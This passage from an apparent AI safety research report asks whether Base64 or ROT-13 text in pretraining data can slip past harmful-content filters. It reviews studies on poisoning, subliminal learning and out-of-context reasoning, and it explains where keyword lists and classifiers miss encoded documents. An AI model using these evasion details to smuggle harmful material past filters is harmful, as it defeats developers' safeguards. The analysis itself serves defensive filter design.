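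If encoded text behaves similarly, obscure facts, which include much specialised dangerous knowledge, would be the least likely to transfer. But Oji and colleagues tested transfer from the main training language to a new one, whereas learning from encoded documents would require transfer from a rare form to the main one.

### Using facts that the prompt does not mention

A model that has stored a fact may still not use it when a question is worded differently. Researchers use the term "out-of-context reasoning" for the ability to use facts from training that do not appear in the prompt.

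Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), in *Taken out of context*, fine-tuned models on descriptions of fictional chatbots, such as "The Pangolin chatbot answers in German", then tested whether the models would answer as Pangolin in German without any examples. When the training data repeated each description word for word, accuracy was close to zero. When at least a tenth of the data was paraphrases, accuracy rose above the 2 per cent that an untrained model achieved, and larger models did better. So a model trained on a web corpus with many identical copies of one encoded message may learn to reproduce the string without being able to use the information in it.

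A harder version of the test required the models to combine two facts from separate documents, such as which company made Pangolin and which language Pangolin used. They succeeded only partly, even with paraphrases. Learning from an encoded document also requires combining information from separate documents, since the model usually learns the decoding rule elsewhere. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) shows that models can use facts from earlier training to make inferences about later data. A model that learns ROT-13 from tutorials and then encounters ROT-13 posts would receive the information in the same order.

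*Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) studied whether a model could work out dangerous knowledge that developers had removed from its training data. In one test, GPT-3.5 was fine-tuned on the distances between known cities and an unnamed "City 50337". No document named the city, but the model could often identify it as Paris and answer questions about its country and food. The model saw about 5,000 examples for each unnamed city, all in readable text and within one short period of fine-tuning. This kind of inference was also unreliable, especially for smaller models learning complex patterns.

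Deleting every explicit statement of a fact therefore doesn't guarantee that a model will not learn it. This is weaker evidence about encoded text, because the difficulty for Treutlein and colleagues' models was combining clues they could already read, whereas the difficulty with an encoded document is reading a fact that it states outright.

### How few documents are enough

Encoded documents are rare, but a small number of documents can sometimes change a model's behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on data that included documents linking a particular phrase to meaningless output. Models of every size learned the link from 250 such documents, but not from 100. For the largest model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 per cent of the training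 tokens.

If one token in a million in FineWeb were encoded, the encoded text would amount to about 9,000 documents of the length that Souly and colleagues used, far more than 250. But their documents all taught the same simple behaviour in plain text, while encoded web pages cover thousands of unrelated subjects. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text also gradually weakened a similar learned behaviour.

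How well models memorise facts and passages seems to depend more on how common they are in the corpus. For *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) inserted book passages, biographies and test questions into the pretraining data of models with 1 and 8 billion parameters. The models memorised a text less well when the same number of copies appeared in a 500-billion-token corpus than in a 100-billion-token one, and could forget text that did not appear again later in training. The two results can both be true, because Souly and colleagues' documents reinforced one behaviour, while Wei and colleagues' models had to memorise many different texts.

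Gu, Lyu and colleagues found that a model can learn almost nothing from a large set of facts until those facts make up a certain share of its training data (*Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, 2025). They mixed invented biographies with web text. A 410-million-parameter model learned almost nothing about the people when biographies made up 30 per cent or less of the data, but answered about 80 per cent of questions correctly at 40 per cent. At a 20 per cent share, longer training did not help, even after the model had seen each biography about 200 times.

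Gu and colleagues explain this by limited capacity. A small model uses its capacity for whatever reduces its total loss most, and learning facts about individual people reduces loss less than learning general patterns in web text. Their thresholds don't apply directly to encoded documents, because more than a million biographies had to share a small model's capacity. Larger models also had lower thresholds. But the same reasoning suggests that a model would use little capacity on a small amount of hard-to-predict encoded text.

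A single encoded document is unlikely to have much effect on a model. *Position* (2026), a paper calling for more research on how models change during training, reports that models need substantial repetition to memorise text word for word. Texts that a model appears to have memorised after one exposure are often ones it could have reconstructed from common patterns. A random-looking Base64 string offers few such patterns unless the model can decode it.

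### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025, Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a model can pass on a preference through data that never mentions it, an effect they called subliminal learning. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) summarises the experiment. Cloud's team told a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a "student", a copy of the same model without that instruction, on the numbers. The student became 48 percentage points more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. Misaligned teachers also passed on misaligned behaviour, even after the team removed numbers with negative associations.

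Gisler and colleagues found a similar effect in ordinary prose. Their teacher, GPT-4.1 nano, paraphrased sentences that had nothing to do with animals, and strict filters removed any paraphrase that changed the meaning. Students of a teacher that preferred dolphins chose dolphins 19.1 points more often than students trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases. When the sentences insulted dolphins, the increase was still 18.1 points. The effect varied by animal. The increase was 11.1 points for eagles and less than 3 for elephants and wolves, and there was no statistically significant change for owls.

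The teacher's preference slightly changes how often it chooses particular numbers or words, and the student picks up these small statistical differences. No rule decodes the numbers into the word "owl", so a filter that decoded every string in the data would find nothing. The signal is also imprecise. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (Zhao and Zhong, 2026) reports that in 678 of 900 cases, training increased the probability of some other trait more than that of the teacher's own. For example, a teacher that preferred emerald could make its student favour green.

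*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu et al., 2026) argues that the effect depends on the fine-tuning method. LoRA uses fewer computing resources than fine-tuning all of a model's parameters. It leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains a small set of new ones. A setting called the rank controls how much the new parameters can change the model. Nief and colleagues found that transmission was strongest at intermediate ranks, weaker at low and high ones, and absent when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

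It also depended on the system prompt, the instructions given to a model before a conversation. One student named the wolf in 50.4 per cent of answers when tested with the same system prompt as in training, but in 12.9 per cent without one. The rate before training was 8.9 per cent.

Other researchers consider the effect more general. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found that one consistent change to the student's internal activity explained most of the effect across several LoRA settings, whether the training data was numbers, code or paraphrases. In *Defence Against the Dark Arts of Distillation*, Egan, Gilligan-Lee and colleagues (2026) cite a theorem by Cloud and colleagues, which shows that if student and teacher start from the same parameters, one sufficiently small training step on anything the teacher writes moves the student's parameters towards the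 teacher's. That movement may be too small to change the student's behaviour, so the theorem doesn't contradict Nief and colleagues.

Subliminal learning has little relevance to most encoded web pages because it depends on a teacher and student that share the same starting model, while people and simple programs produce most encoded text. Pretraining also updates all of a model's parameters, and Nief and colleagues found no effect under that condition. However, the research shows that inspecting a document's content, even after decoding it, can't rule out every influence on a model. This limitation matters more for developers who train models on text written by other models.

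### How much this could matter in a real corpus

Models probably learn very little from encoded documents. Routine cleaning removes most pages that are entirely encoded, and the remaining encoded passages rarely repeat the same fact often enough for a model to learn it.

Models must also decode the text while predicting it, without writing out any steps. Early in training, they probably can't do this at all. Even fully trained, the open models that Fang and Marks prompted could not write readable ROT-13, although Claude 3.5 Haiku could. This is only indirect evidence about decoding, because writing a cipher is harder than reading one.

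Finally, much encoded content probably also exists in plain text. If t is the value of an encoded copy relative to a plain one, a fact's effective number of copies is

plain copies + t × encoded copies

If a fact has 1,000 plain copies and 20 encoded ones, the encoded copies would have only the effect of 2 per cent more plain copies, even if a model learned as much from each encoded copy as from a plain one (t = 1).

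If a filter removes 99 per cent of the plain copies in this calculation but misses all the encoded ones, 10 plain and 20 encoded copies remain, and the encoded share rises from 2 to 67 per cent. Together, the encoded copies are equivalent to less than one-fifth of a plain copy if t is 0.009, the score for English and Arabic, but to about 14 plain copies if t is 0.718, the score for mixed copies of English. The latter is more than the 10 plain copies that remain. If the filter removed every plain copy, the encoded copies would be the only direct source of the content.

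Better decoding could also raise t. The best models in *Base64Bench* decoded most strings without written reasoning, so a future model might understand encoded passages during pretraining. A reasoning model that had memorised an encoded passage could also decode it later.

For most subjects, encoded documents are unlikely to have a significant effect on what a model learns, because they are rare and the same content also appears in plain text. The risk is more plausible when a developer has thoroughly removed material from plain text but many copies remain in a common encoding. Even then, the filter in the example reduces the effective number of copies from about 1,000 to between 10 and 30, so filtering still helps if it misses the encoded copies.

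### An experiment to measure the effect

Researchers could estimate t directly by adding invented, harmless facts to a pretraining corpus in encoded form. They could follow the design of *Hubble*, in which Wei and colleagues trained pairs of models on the same corpus, one with inserted texts and one without, and randomly chose whether each text appeared 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times. The insertions made up only 0.08 per cent of the smaller corpus and did not reduce the models' general abilities. *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining* (2026) compared two 3-billion-parameter models trained on the same data in different formats, which is close to comparing plain and encoded text. The developers of *Apertus* (2025), a full-scale open model, inserted book passages between 1 and 128 times, so the approach can be used beyond small research models.

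For encoded text, the researchers would randomly assign each fact to appear in plain text, ROT-13 or Base64, and vary the number of copies from zero to 1,000. Some facts would appear in many paraphrases and others in identical copies, to test whether Berglund and colleagues' result also holds here. They would estimate t by fitting Gaber and colleagues' equation to the plain and encoded copies.

Separate runs would use three corpora, one with no decoding examples (such as tutorials), one with the usual number and one with many more. If t rose with the number of examples, that would suggest that they help models learn from other encoded documents.

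*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) shows that researchers can combine many pretraining experiments in one run, so each run could test every encoding and number of copies. Decoding examples affect the whole model, so each level of decoding examples would need its own run. Testing three levels at two model sizes, with and without the invented facts, would take 12 runs. Based on the compute Gaber and colleagues report, the six small runs would need about 144 GPU-hours in total, and the six 7-billion-parameter runs would need 72,000 to 90,000.

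Each model would answer questions about the facts in the original encoding and in plain language, first directly and then with written reasoning.

| In the encoding | In plain language, directly | In plain language, with reasoning | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | Correct | Correct | The model stored the fact in a form it can use in plain language |
| Correct | Guessing | Correct | The model memorised the encoded text and decoded it later |
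| Correct | Guessing | Guessing | The model can use the fact only in encoded form |
| Guessing | Guessing | Guessing | The model did not learn the fact, or could not read the questions |

The researchers would also have to test each model's decoding on new strings. If a model can't decode Base64, its failure to learn from Base64 documents is not evidence about models that can. The wrong answers in the multiple-choice questions should be close to the right one, because Oji and colleagues found that easy alternatives made transfer look much stronger than it was. A model may get a question about "Arqous" wrong only because it has never seen the name in plain text, so some of the names should also appear in plain sentences that do not reveal the fact.

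A small pilot could give a misleading result, because Gu and colleagues found that larger models can suddenly learn facts that smaller ones don't. The timing of the encoded documents may also matter, since a model can't decode them early in training and may forget them less if they appear late. *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?* (2024) inserted fictional passages during training and measured how the probability of the right answer changed afterwards. Researchers could do the same with encoded passages to see whether the probability of the plain-language answer begins to rise only once the model has learned to decode.

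## How filters for harmful documents work and why encoded text can pass them

How much a model could learn from an encoded document matters only if the document passes the filters applied before training. Filters for harmful content target particular subjects or kinds of harm, unlike the quality rules that developers use to clean web text. Researchers have described several of these filters in enough detail to trace how a document would move through them. None of these studies appears to have tested encoded text, so how the filters would treat it can only be inferred from their design.

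### A keyword list followed by a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to stop language models from learning biology that could help someone build a weapon. As a safer stand-in for that knowledge, they used the subjects covered by WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test on topics such as virology and the genetic modification of viruses.

Their filter has two stages. In the first, a program searches each document for 6,178 specialist terms, such as the names of viruses and laboratory materials. To build the list, a large language model extracted terms from 15,231 scientific papers on the target subjects, and the researchers dropped those that were also common in general biology papers. Documents with fewer than two of the listed terms, which made up 91.58 per cent of about 410 million pretraining documents, stay in the corpus without further review.

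The remaining 8.42 per cent, or about 35 million documents, can go to ModernBERT-Large, a 395-million-parameter classifier that the researchers fine-tuned on about 198,000 labelled documents. The classifier estimates the probability that a document contains the target knowledge. It splits long documents into chunks and flags the whole document if any chunk scores above a threshold. The researchers set this threshold low, at 0.0105, because they preferred removing too much to removing too little. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter would have removed only 0.94 per cent of pretraining documents.

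Building the filter and running both stages on all the training data took 0.83 per cent as much computing as training one model. The total was low because the keyword search takes very little computing and leaves less than a tenth of the corpus for the classifier to process.

On labelled test documents, the keyword list caught 98 per cent of those on the target subjects (its recall). Between 44 and 58 per cent of the documents it flagged were on target (its precision), depending on the test set. The researchers did not measure recall or precision on the real corpus, but they found obvious mistakes among the documents they inspected. Even with the classifier's review, the filter removed an article about oil prices during the COVID-19 pandemic and another about a cancelled basketball tournament.

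O'Brien and colleagues considered whether the classifier would recognise the same knowledge in other forms. Nearly all of their expert-labelled examples were scientific papers, so they had a language model rewrite many of them as lectures, exams and articles, all in plain English.

### What the filtered models knew

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each. The last 50 billion tokens formed a final stage with more scientific text and worked instructions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for four of the models. "Keywords" means the researchers deleted every document with two or more terms, and "both" means the classifier reviewed those documents first.

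| Filter in main stage | Filter in final stage | Target subjects, multiple choice | Target subjects, without options | General ability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Keywords | Keywords | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Keywords | Both | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Both | Both | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on either test of the target subjects. In the test without options, the model is never shown the four answers together, and the researchers compare the probability it assigns to each one. The filtered models scored close to chance on this test. On the multiple-choice test, filtering removed about half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of the remaining advantage may reflect skill at multiple-choice tests. The researchers had already discarded 405 questions that three other models answered correctly without seeing the question,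 but subtler clues to the answers may remain.

Filtering also made the knowledge hard to restore. O'Brien and colleagues fine-tuned the models for up to 10,000 steps on 305 million tokens about the target subjects. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models with safeguards added after pretraining. The researchers acknowledge that 10,000 steps does not take much computing, but suggest that suitable training text would be expensive to collect. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) describes strict filtering as the most tamper-resistant safeguard yet.

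However, filtering does not stop a model from using harmful information in its prompt. The researchers wrote 1,000 questions based on the abstracts of biology papers, and the filtered models did well when the prompt included the relevant abstract. They lacked the facts but could still read and reason about biology. Similarly, a filtered model that can decode Base64 could probably use an encoded passage in its prompt, although nobody appears to have tested this.

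Filtering also seems to work better for facts than for general behaviour. O'Brien and colleagues tested a smaller model whose developers had filtered out toxic and harmful text, and found it little better than an unfiltered one at resisting harmful fine-tuning. They suggest that precise knowledge comes from a few documents, while a tendency such as rudeness or compliance does not depend on particular documents. If so, encoded documents that a filter misses matter mainly when they contain specialised facts.

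### Anthropic's comparison of classifiers

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker et al., Anthropic, 2025) compared six methods of finding text about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The one that needed the least compute measured how densely names from a list appeared in a document. Another, FastText, used pairs of neighbouring words. A third used a small language model fine-tuned on labelled examples, and a fourth gave the much larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet a written description of harmful content to apply.

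Another method, holdout loss, compared the predictions of an ordinary language model with those of a model specialised in harmful text about weapons. If the specialised model predicted a document much better, the document was probably harmful.

The team had no labelled documents to test these methods on, so it generated some. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote harmless documents by answering ordinary chemistry and biology questions. A version without the usual refusals wrote harmful ones by answering questions from the WMDP tests. The researchers then measured each classifier's F1 score, which combines precision (P) and recall (R):

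F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

The F1 score is high only if precision and recall are both high. For example, O'Brien and colleagues' keyword list had 98 per cent recall on one test set but only 58 per cent precision, so its F1 score was 0.73. In Anthropic's tests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet had the best F1 score, at 0.96, and the small fine-tuned model came second, at 0.94.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet was too expensive to run on the whole corpus, so the team scanned it with the small model. They tried the small model alone, with the list of names, and with Claude 3.5 Sonnet as a second step. For each version, they trained models from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data and compared the results.

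With the small model alone, accuracy on harmful multiple-choice questions fell from 33.7 to 30.8 per cent. Guessing would score 25 per cent, so the advantage over guessing shrank by a third, from 8.7 to 5.8 points. Scores on science, mathematics, code and prose did not fall significantly. Adding the list of names did not consistently help.

Adding Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the filter worse, even though it had the best F1 score. Models trained on data filtered this way did slightly better on the harmful questions than models trained on unfiltered data. Chen and colleagues suggest that real pretraining documents differed too much from the synthetic ones in the test, and that a written description may capture harm less well than labelled examples.

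### Testing filters on artificial encoded examples

Testing a filter on encoded text is difficult because no labelled collection of harmful encoded web pages appears to exist. The obvious substitute is to convert harmful test documents to Base64, but a filter that does well on these could still do poorly on real pages. A real page may contain only part of an encoded message, split it across lines or surround it with English. It may also contain encoded images and random keys, which a classifier would have to tell apart from encoded prose.

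The classifier may also learn to detect the encoding instead of the harm. If every encoded example in the test is harmful, a rule that flags all Base64 gets a perfect score. The test therefore needs harmless encoded documents too, just as tests of refusal need harmless encoded requests.

An ordinary test would not reveal the problem either, because encoded documents are rare. Suppose that one harmful document in 1,000 is encoded, and that a filter catches 98 per cent of the plain ones and none of the encoded ones. Its overall recall is still 97.9 per cent. To detect the failure, researchers would have to report recall on encoded documents separately. *No Safe Dose* (2026), a study of image generators, similarly notes that when a filter labels training data as 0 per cent unsafe, that figure is only as reliable as the filter.

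The most convincing test would be to train models on the filtered data and test them for harmful knowledge, as Chen and colleagues did. If the tests found little, the result would be hard to interpret for encoded documents, because models may learn little from them even when the filter misses every one.

### Grading harm across the web

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) built a filter that covers a much wider range of harm than weapons, in five categories: hate and violence, ideological harm such as misinformation, sexual content, illegal activities, and self-inflicted harm. The filter rates each page as safe, topical or toxic in each category. A topical page discusses a harmful subject for a legitimate purpose, such as suicide prevention, while a toxic page promotes the harm or gives instructions for it.

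The researchers wrote detailed instructions for GPT-4o and used it to label three million web pages.

| Corpus | Toxic pages | Topical pages |
|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 10.6% |

Although FineWeb had been extensively cleaned, its share of toxic pages was almost as high as that of the raw Common Crawl. It also had about three times the share of topical pages, which a crude filter could easily remove by mistake.

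GPT-4o's labels were imperfect, with an F1 score of 0.83 for toxic content on 491 pages that two experts had labelled. Given the same instructions, Gemini 2 Flash scored only 0.64 and Gemma 2 27B scored 0.35.

Mendu and colleagues then used about 253,000 of GPT-4o's labels to train HarmFormer, a classifier with 149 million parameters. It takes up to 1,024 tokens of text and classifies them separately for each category of harm. Its overall F1 score for toxic content was 0.85, but category scores ranged from 0.91 for sexual content to 0.51 for hate and violence. These scores measure agreement with GPT-4o, so HarmFormer may have learned some of GPT-4o's mistakes. The study covers only English, and the researchers have not yet trained a language model on data filtered this way.

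HarmFormer's limit of 1,024 tokens is more restrictive for encoded text, which uses more tokens per word. At the rates in Zychlinski and Kainan's example, the limit would cover about 820 words of plain text but only about 360 words of letter-shifted text. The figures for HarmFormer would differ because it uses a different tokenizer.

### Filtering tokens instead of documents

Deleting a whole document also deletes any harmless text in it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, tested the more precise approach of filtering individual tokens, using medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu and tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving related knowledge, especially biology.

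One version, loss masking, lets the model read the medical tokens but does not train it to predict them. The other, removal, also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never sees the original.

Labelling individual tokens by hand would be impractical, so Rathi and Radford used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks down a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, many of which correspond to recognisable topics. They labelled a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two medical features, then extended the label to neighbouring tokens with weaker signs of medical content. They used these labels to train a classifier that needs much less compute. It uses the text on both sides of a token, because a word such as "virus" can refer to medicine or computing. The classifier's F1 score on web text was 0.89.

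About 77 per cent of documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier flagged 18 per cent of documents, but only about half of the tokens in those documents were medical. Document filtering therefore missed many short medical passages and removed a lot of non-medical text. In tests on 521-million-parameter models, token filtering suppressed medical knowledge as well as document filtering did, with less damage to knowledge of biology.

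Token removal and document filtering both became more effective as models grew. At 1.8 billion parameters, a model trained with token removal predicted medical text so poorly that an unfiltered model could match it with about one seven-thousandth of the compute. Matching a model trained with document filtering took about one-thirtieth. The filtered models scored around chance on two tests based on medical exams.

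Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, also tried to remove medical knowledge. In addition to filtering out medical documents, they adjusted the model at regular intervals during pretraining to make it worse at predicting the most medical of those documents. They then measured how much fine-tuning on medical papers a 1-billion-parameter model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. It needed about 100,000 tokens after document filtering, 230,000 after token filtering and 2.1 million with their method.

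These numbers are far below the 305 million tokens in O'Brien and colleagues' experiment, but the two studies measured different things. A model may quickly get better at predicting the vocabulary and style of medical papers without learning to answer hard questions about them.

Glarou and Jaggi's method could in principle weaken what models learned from documents the filter missed, because it made the models worse at medical text and questions in general. Whether it would also weaken what models learned from encoded documents is unknown.

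### Random mistakes and systematic ones

No classifier labels every token correctly, so Rathi and Radford tested how labeling errors affect filtering. They randomly reversed some of their classifier's labels and trained models on data filtered with the altered labels. When the error rate was low, even a small increase made filtering much less effective.

They also found a partial remedy, which is to lower the classifier's threshold so that it removes almost all medical text, along with a good deal of harmless text. A large enough model can still learn most harmless subjects from what is left, so even a poor classifier can work as a filter, given enough compute.

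This remedy probably wouldn't work for encoded text. Random errors affect all kinds of medical text equally, so the filter still removes most statements of a fact. But a classifier that can't read Base64 misses every Base64 copy. Lowering the threshold helps only if the classifier scores harmful encoded text higher than harmless encoded text. Otherwise, the developer would have to remove nearly all encoded text, and perhaps much of the ordinary text with similar scores.

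Rathi and Radford also say that very capable models might learn dangerous skills from the few examples that get through a filter. They suggest testing this on models with more than 7 billion parameters.

### What happens to a fully encoded document

If someone converts an entire article on a target subject to Base64 or ROT-13, quality rules would probably remove it from a web corpus, but it might survive in a collection with looser rules, such as an archive of raw emails. The table compares this article with two pages that each contain an encoded passage inside English text. The entries are predictions.

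| Filter | Fully encoded article | Encoded passage, harmless English page | Encoded passage, English page on the target subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword list alone | Kept | Kept | Removed |
| Keyword list, then classifier | Kept; classifier never sees it | Kept; classifier never sees it | Probably removed |
| Anthropic's small model | Probably kept | Probably kept | Probably removed |
| HarmFormer | Probably labelled safe | Labelled safe | Depends on the English text |
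| Token filtering | Probably kept | Passage probably kept | English removed; passage may stay |
| Large model with instructions | May be recognised | May be recognised | Probably removed |

The result is clearest for the keyword list. The listed term "pathogen" becomes "cngubtra" in ROT-13 and "cGF0aG9nZW4=" in Base64, and the program finds neither because it searches for the original spelling. A chance match is also very unlikely. Even if the search ignores capitals, "ul131", a viral gene name and one of the shorter terms on the list, would appear at only about one position in 268 million in random Base64 text, and a document needs two terms to be flagged. The program therefore keeps the article, which never reaches the classifier.

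Milder disguises can also get a document past the filter. Replacing one letter of "pathogen" with a Cyrillic look-alike prevents an exact keyword match. ModernBERT might still have classified the document correctly from the surrounding words, but the keyword filter would not have passed the document on to it.

It is harder to predict what a classifier would do if it received an encoded document. The classifiers here have a few hundred million parameters or fewer, apart from Anthropic's small model, whose size Chen and colleagues don't give. Much larger models often fail to decode common encodings, as Llama 3.1 8B did with Base64. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* also reports that none of the models tested, including one with 32 billion parameters, could decode ROT-13. A small classifier therefore almost certainly can't recover the meaning of an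 encoded article.

ModernBERT would still give the article a score, and that score could be high for reasons other than harmful content. O'Brien and colleagues trained it only on English, and they suspect this is why it wrongly flagged some translation exercises, including one that mentioned drought monitoring. The threshold is about 0.01, so slight uncertainty is enough to remove a document. ModernBERT might therefore delete many encoded documents, both harmful and harmless, if they ever got past the keyword list and reached it.

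HarmFormer would have had few encoded pages to learn from, because such pages are rare in web corpora. GPT-4o can decode some common ciphers, so it might have labelled a few of these pages correctly, but so few examples would not train a small classifier to decode text.

The holdout-loss method is the least predictable on encoded text. Chen and colleagues based it on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which could decode some ciphers very accurately in Maskey and colleagues' tests. If the specialised model partly decoded the article, it might predict the next words better than the ordinary model and reveal the harm. If neither model decoded it, both would predict it badly and comparing them would not reveal the harm.

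### What happens to a mixed page

Most filters classify a page that mixes English and encoded text by its English text. If that text is harmless, the encoded passage probably stays in the corpus. Quality rules add little protection because they mostly test a page's form rather than its meaning. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) found a page of computer-generated nonsense in FineWeb that the corpus's language filter had scored as English with 0.985 confidence.

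Document filtering can remove an encoded passage without detecting it if the English text in the same document is about the target subject. The keyword list would flag a forum thread that names two viruses and then gives further details in Base64. The strictest version of O'Brien and colleagues' filter would delete the thread on that basis alone, and the two-stage version would delete it if one chunk of the English looked suspicious. The keyword list's low precision helps here because people who post encoded text about a subject may well mention the subject in plain English nearby.

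Anthropic's list of names could have the opposite result, because it measured how densely the names occurred. A long encoded passage adds length but no names, so it could make a page look less harmful.

Token filtering may do worse than document filtering on such a page, because it could remove the English discussion and leave the encoded details. But the classifier uses the text on both sides of each token, so it might also mark encoded tokens next to medical words. This is more likely for a short encoded string than for a long one, where most of the surrounding tokens are also encoded.

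Even short passages can affect what a model learns. Rathi and Radford cite GPT-2, an early language model that picked up some basic French from English pages with occasional French phrases. But those phrases often came with an English explanation, and French is a natural language with many words that resemble English ones. The closest equivalent for encoded text is a tutorial that shows a message in both encoded and plain form. GPT-2's French is therefore better evidence that mixed pages can teach a model to decode text than that they can teach it the content of encoded passages.

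### The cost of a filter that can decode

Large models can read common encodings, so a developer could ask one to check every document. The cost depends mainly on the size of the filter compared with the size of the model in training. Reading a token takes about two arithmetic operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six. If both models process the same tokens, then

cost of filtering / cost of training ≈ filter parameters / (3 × model parameters)

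O'Brien and colleagues' training run took about 3.1 × 10²² operations. Filtering the same 550 billion tokens with a 70-billion-parameter model would take 2 × 70 billion × 550 billion, or 7.7 × 10²², operations. That is about two and a half times the computation used for training, compared with 0.83 per cent for the filter they used.

The same filter adds a smaller share of training compute when the model being trained is larger. If that model has 700 billion parameters and uses all of them for every token, a 70-billion-parameter filter adds about 3 per cent. The share would be higher if the filter wrote out the decoded text, since generating text is slower than reading it. Developers also discard much of the raw web data before training, so a filter that runs early reads far more tokens than the model is trained on.

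A large model that can decode a text may still fail to recognise that it is harmful. In Li and colleagues' experiments, the signs of harm inside a model were weaker for encoded requests than for plain ones. Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not improve Anthropic's filter, even on plain text.

To save money, developers usually run a cheap filter that selects which documents an expensive one reads. O'Brien and colleagues used a keyword list as the cheap filter, and Chen and colleagues used a small model. If the cheap filter can't read encoded text, the expensive one may never receive that text, even if it could decode it.

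### What developers disclose

Companies say little about how they filter their own corpora. O'Brien and colleagues noted in 2025 that several leading developers had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how they found it, how much there was or how they had checked the results.

Some reports from 2026 are similarly brief. According to *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), Google filtered the training data for its Gemma 4 models to remove certain personal information and other sensitive data. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes removing duplicates, personal information, and sexual and other unsuitable content. It also promises future detection tailored to individual harms. Neither description gives error rates or covers encoded text.

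*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) suggests that developers share filters for material such as instructions for making biological weapons, because none of them benefits from having such material in a corpus. Smaller developers could then use better filters than they could build themselves. A shared filter that misses encoded text would let it into every corpus the filter is used on, but developers would need to fix the filter only once.

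## What annotating encoded text would involve

A filter for harmful documents could cover encoded text if developers first ran a program to find and decode it. No published project appears to have done this for a pretraining corpus, but security and privacy researchers routinely decode hidden strings, and their methods cover most of what is needed. Cory and Küpper's *Addressing Labelled Data Scarcity* (2026) is the closest example. It labels personal information in the data that apps send over the web, some of which is encoded in Base64.

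For a corpus, the work would have six steps.

| Step | Input | Output | Main way it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find candidates | A whole document | Positions of suspicious passages | Misses short passages and letter ciphers |
| Identify the encoding | One passage | Ranked list of likely encodings | Several encodings fit the same string |
| Decode | Passage and likely encoding | Bytes | The string is damaged or has too many layers |
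| Discard binary data | Bytes | Readable text | Loses text stored inside binary files |
| Classify | Readable text and the page around it | Harm scores | Misjudges a fragment without its context |
| Record a label | Results of the other steps | Entry linked to the original passage | Lists unreadable text as safe |

### Finding candidate passages

Pattern matching is the method that takes the least computation. CyberChef, a free tool for decoding data, has a feature called Magic that detects encodings. Its Base64 pattern matches groups of four characters from the Base64 alphabet, with equals signs only at the end. Some English words also fit this pattern, such as "password", which has eight letters but decodes to bytes that are not valid text.

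*Recursive language models for jailbreak detection* (2026) describes a stricter rule for checking prompts. A text must reach a minimum length, have a high enough share of characters from the Base64 alphabet, and decode successfully. The share alone is weak evidence because the alphabet includes ordinary letters, which make up 22 of the 27 characters in "Many hands make light work." The rule runs quickly, but it covers only Base64 and tests a whole text at once. A corpus tool would have to test each unbroken string separately, as StarCoder2's filter does, with a minimum length well below that filter's 64 characters.

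Another method measures entropy, which is high when a string uses many different characters about equally often:

H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the share of the string made up of character i. *Towards the Detection of Malicious Java Packages* (2022) gives the example of "bash", which has an entropy of 2, while its Base64 form has 2.75. The paper warns that entropy can fail on short strings and on encodings with small alphabets, such as hexadecimal. The proverb shows why.

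| Form | Entropy (bits per character) |
|---|---|
| Plain | 4.06 |
| ROT-13 | 4.06 |
| Hexadecimal | 3.36 |
| Base64 | 4.70 |

A search for high entropy would miss the hexadecimal version, which has lower entropy than English. Entropy can never distinguish ROT-13 from plain text, because replacing each letter with another leaves the counts unchanged. Even Base64 is hard to detect this way in short strings. *Measuring Privacy Leakage for IDS Rules* (2013) finds that reliably distinguishing Base64-encoded random data from plain text takes at least about 100 bytes, and the proverb has only 27.

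Letter frequencies work better for ciphers. The most common letter in English is "e", which ROT-13 turns into "r". A program can undo each of the 25 possible shifts and keep the result whose letter frequencies are closest to those of a real language. CyberChef makes this kind of comparison with byte frequencies from Wikipedia, in 38 languages by default. Very short texts have too few letters for reliable statistics, so a developer could also search for common words in encoded form, such as "gur", which is "the" in ROT-13.

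### Identifying the encoding and decoding

Some strings fit more than one encoding. For example, a hexadecimal string is also valid Base64 if its length is a multiple of four. CyberChef tries every encoding whose pattern matches and ranks the results. It ranks a result higher if it has low entropy, the letter frequencies of a known language, or the structure of UTF-8, the usual way of storing text as bytes.

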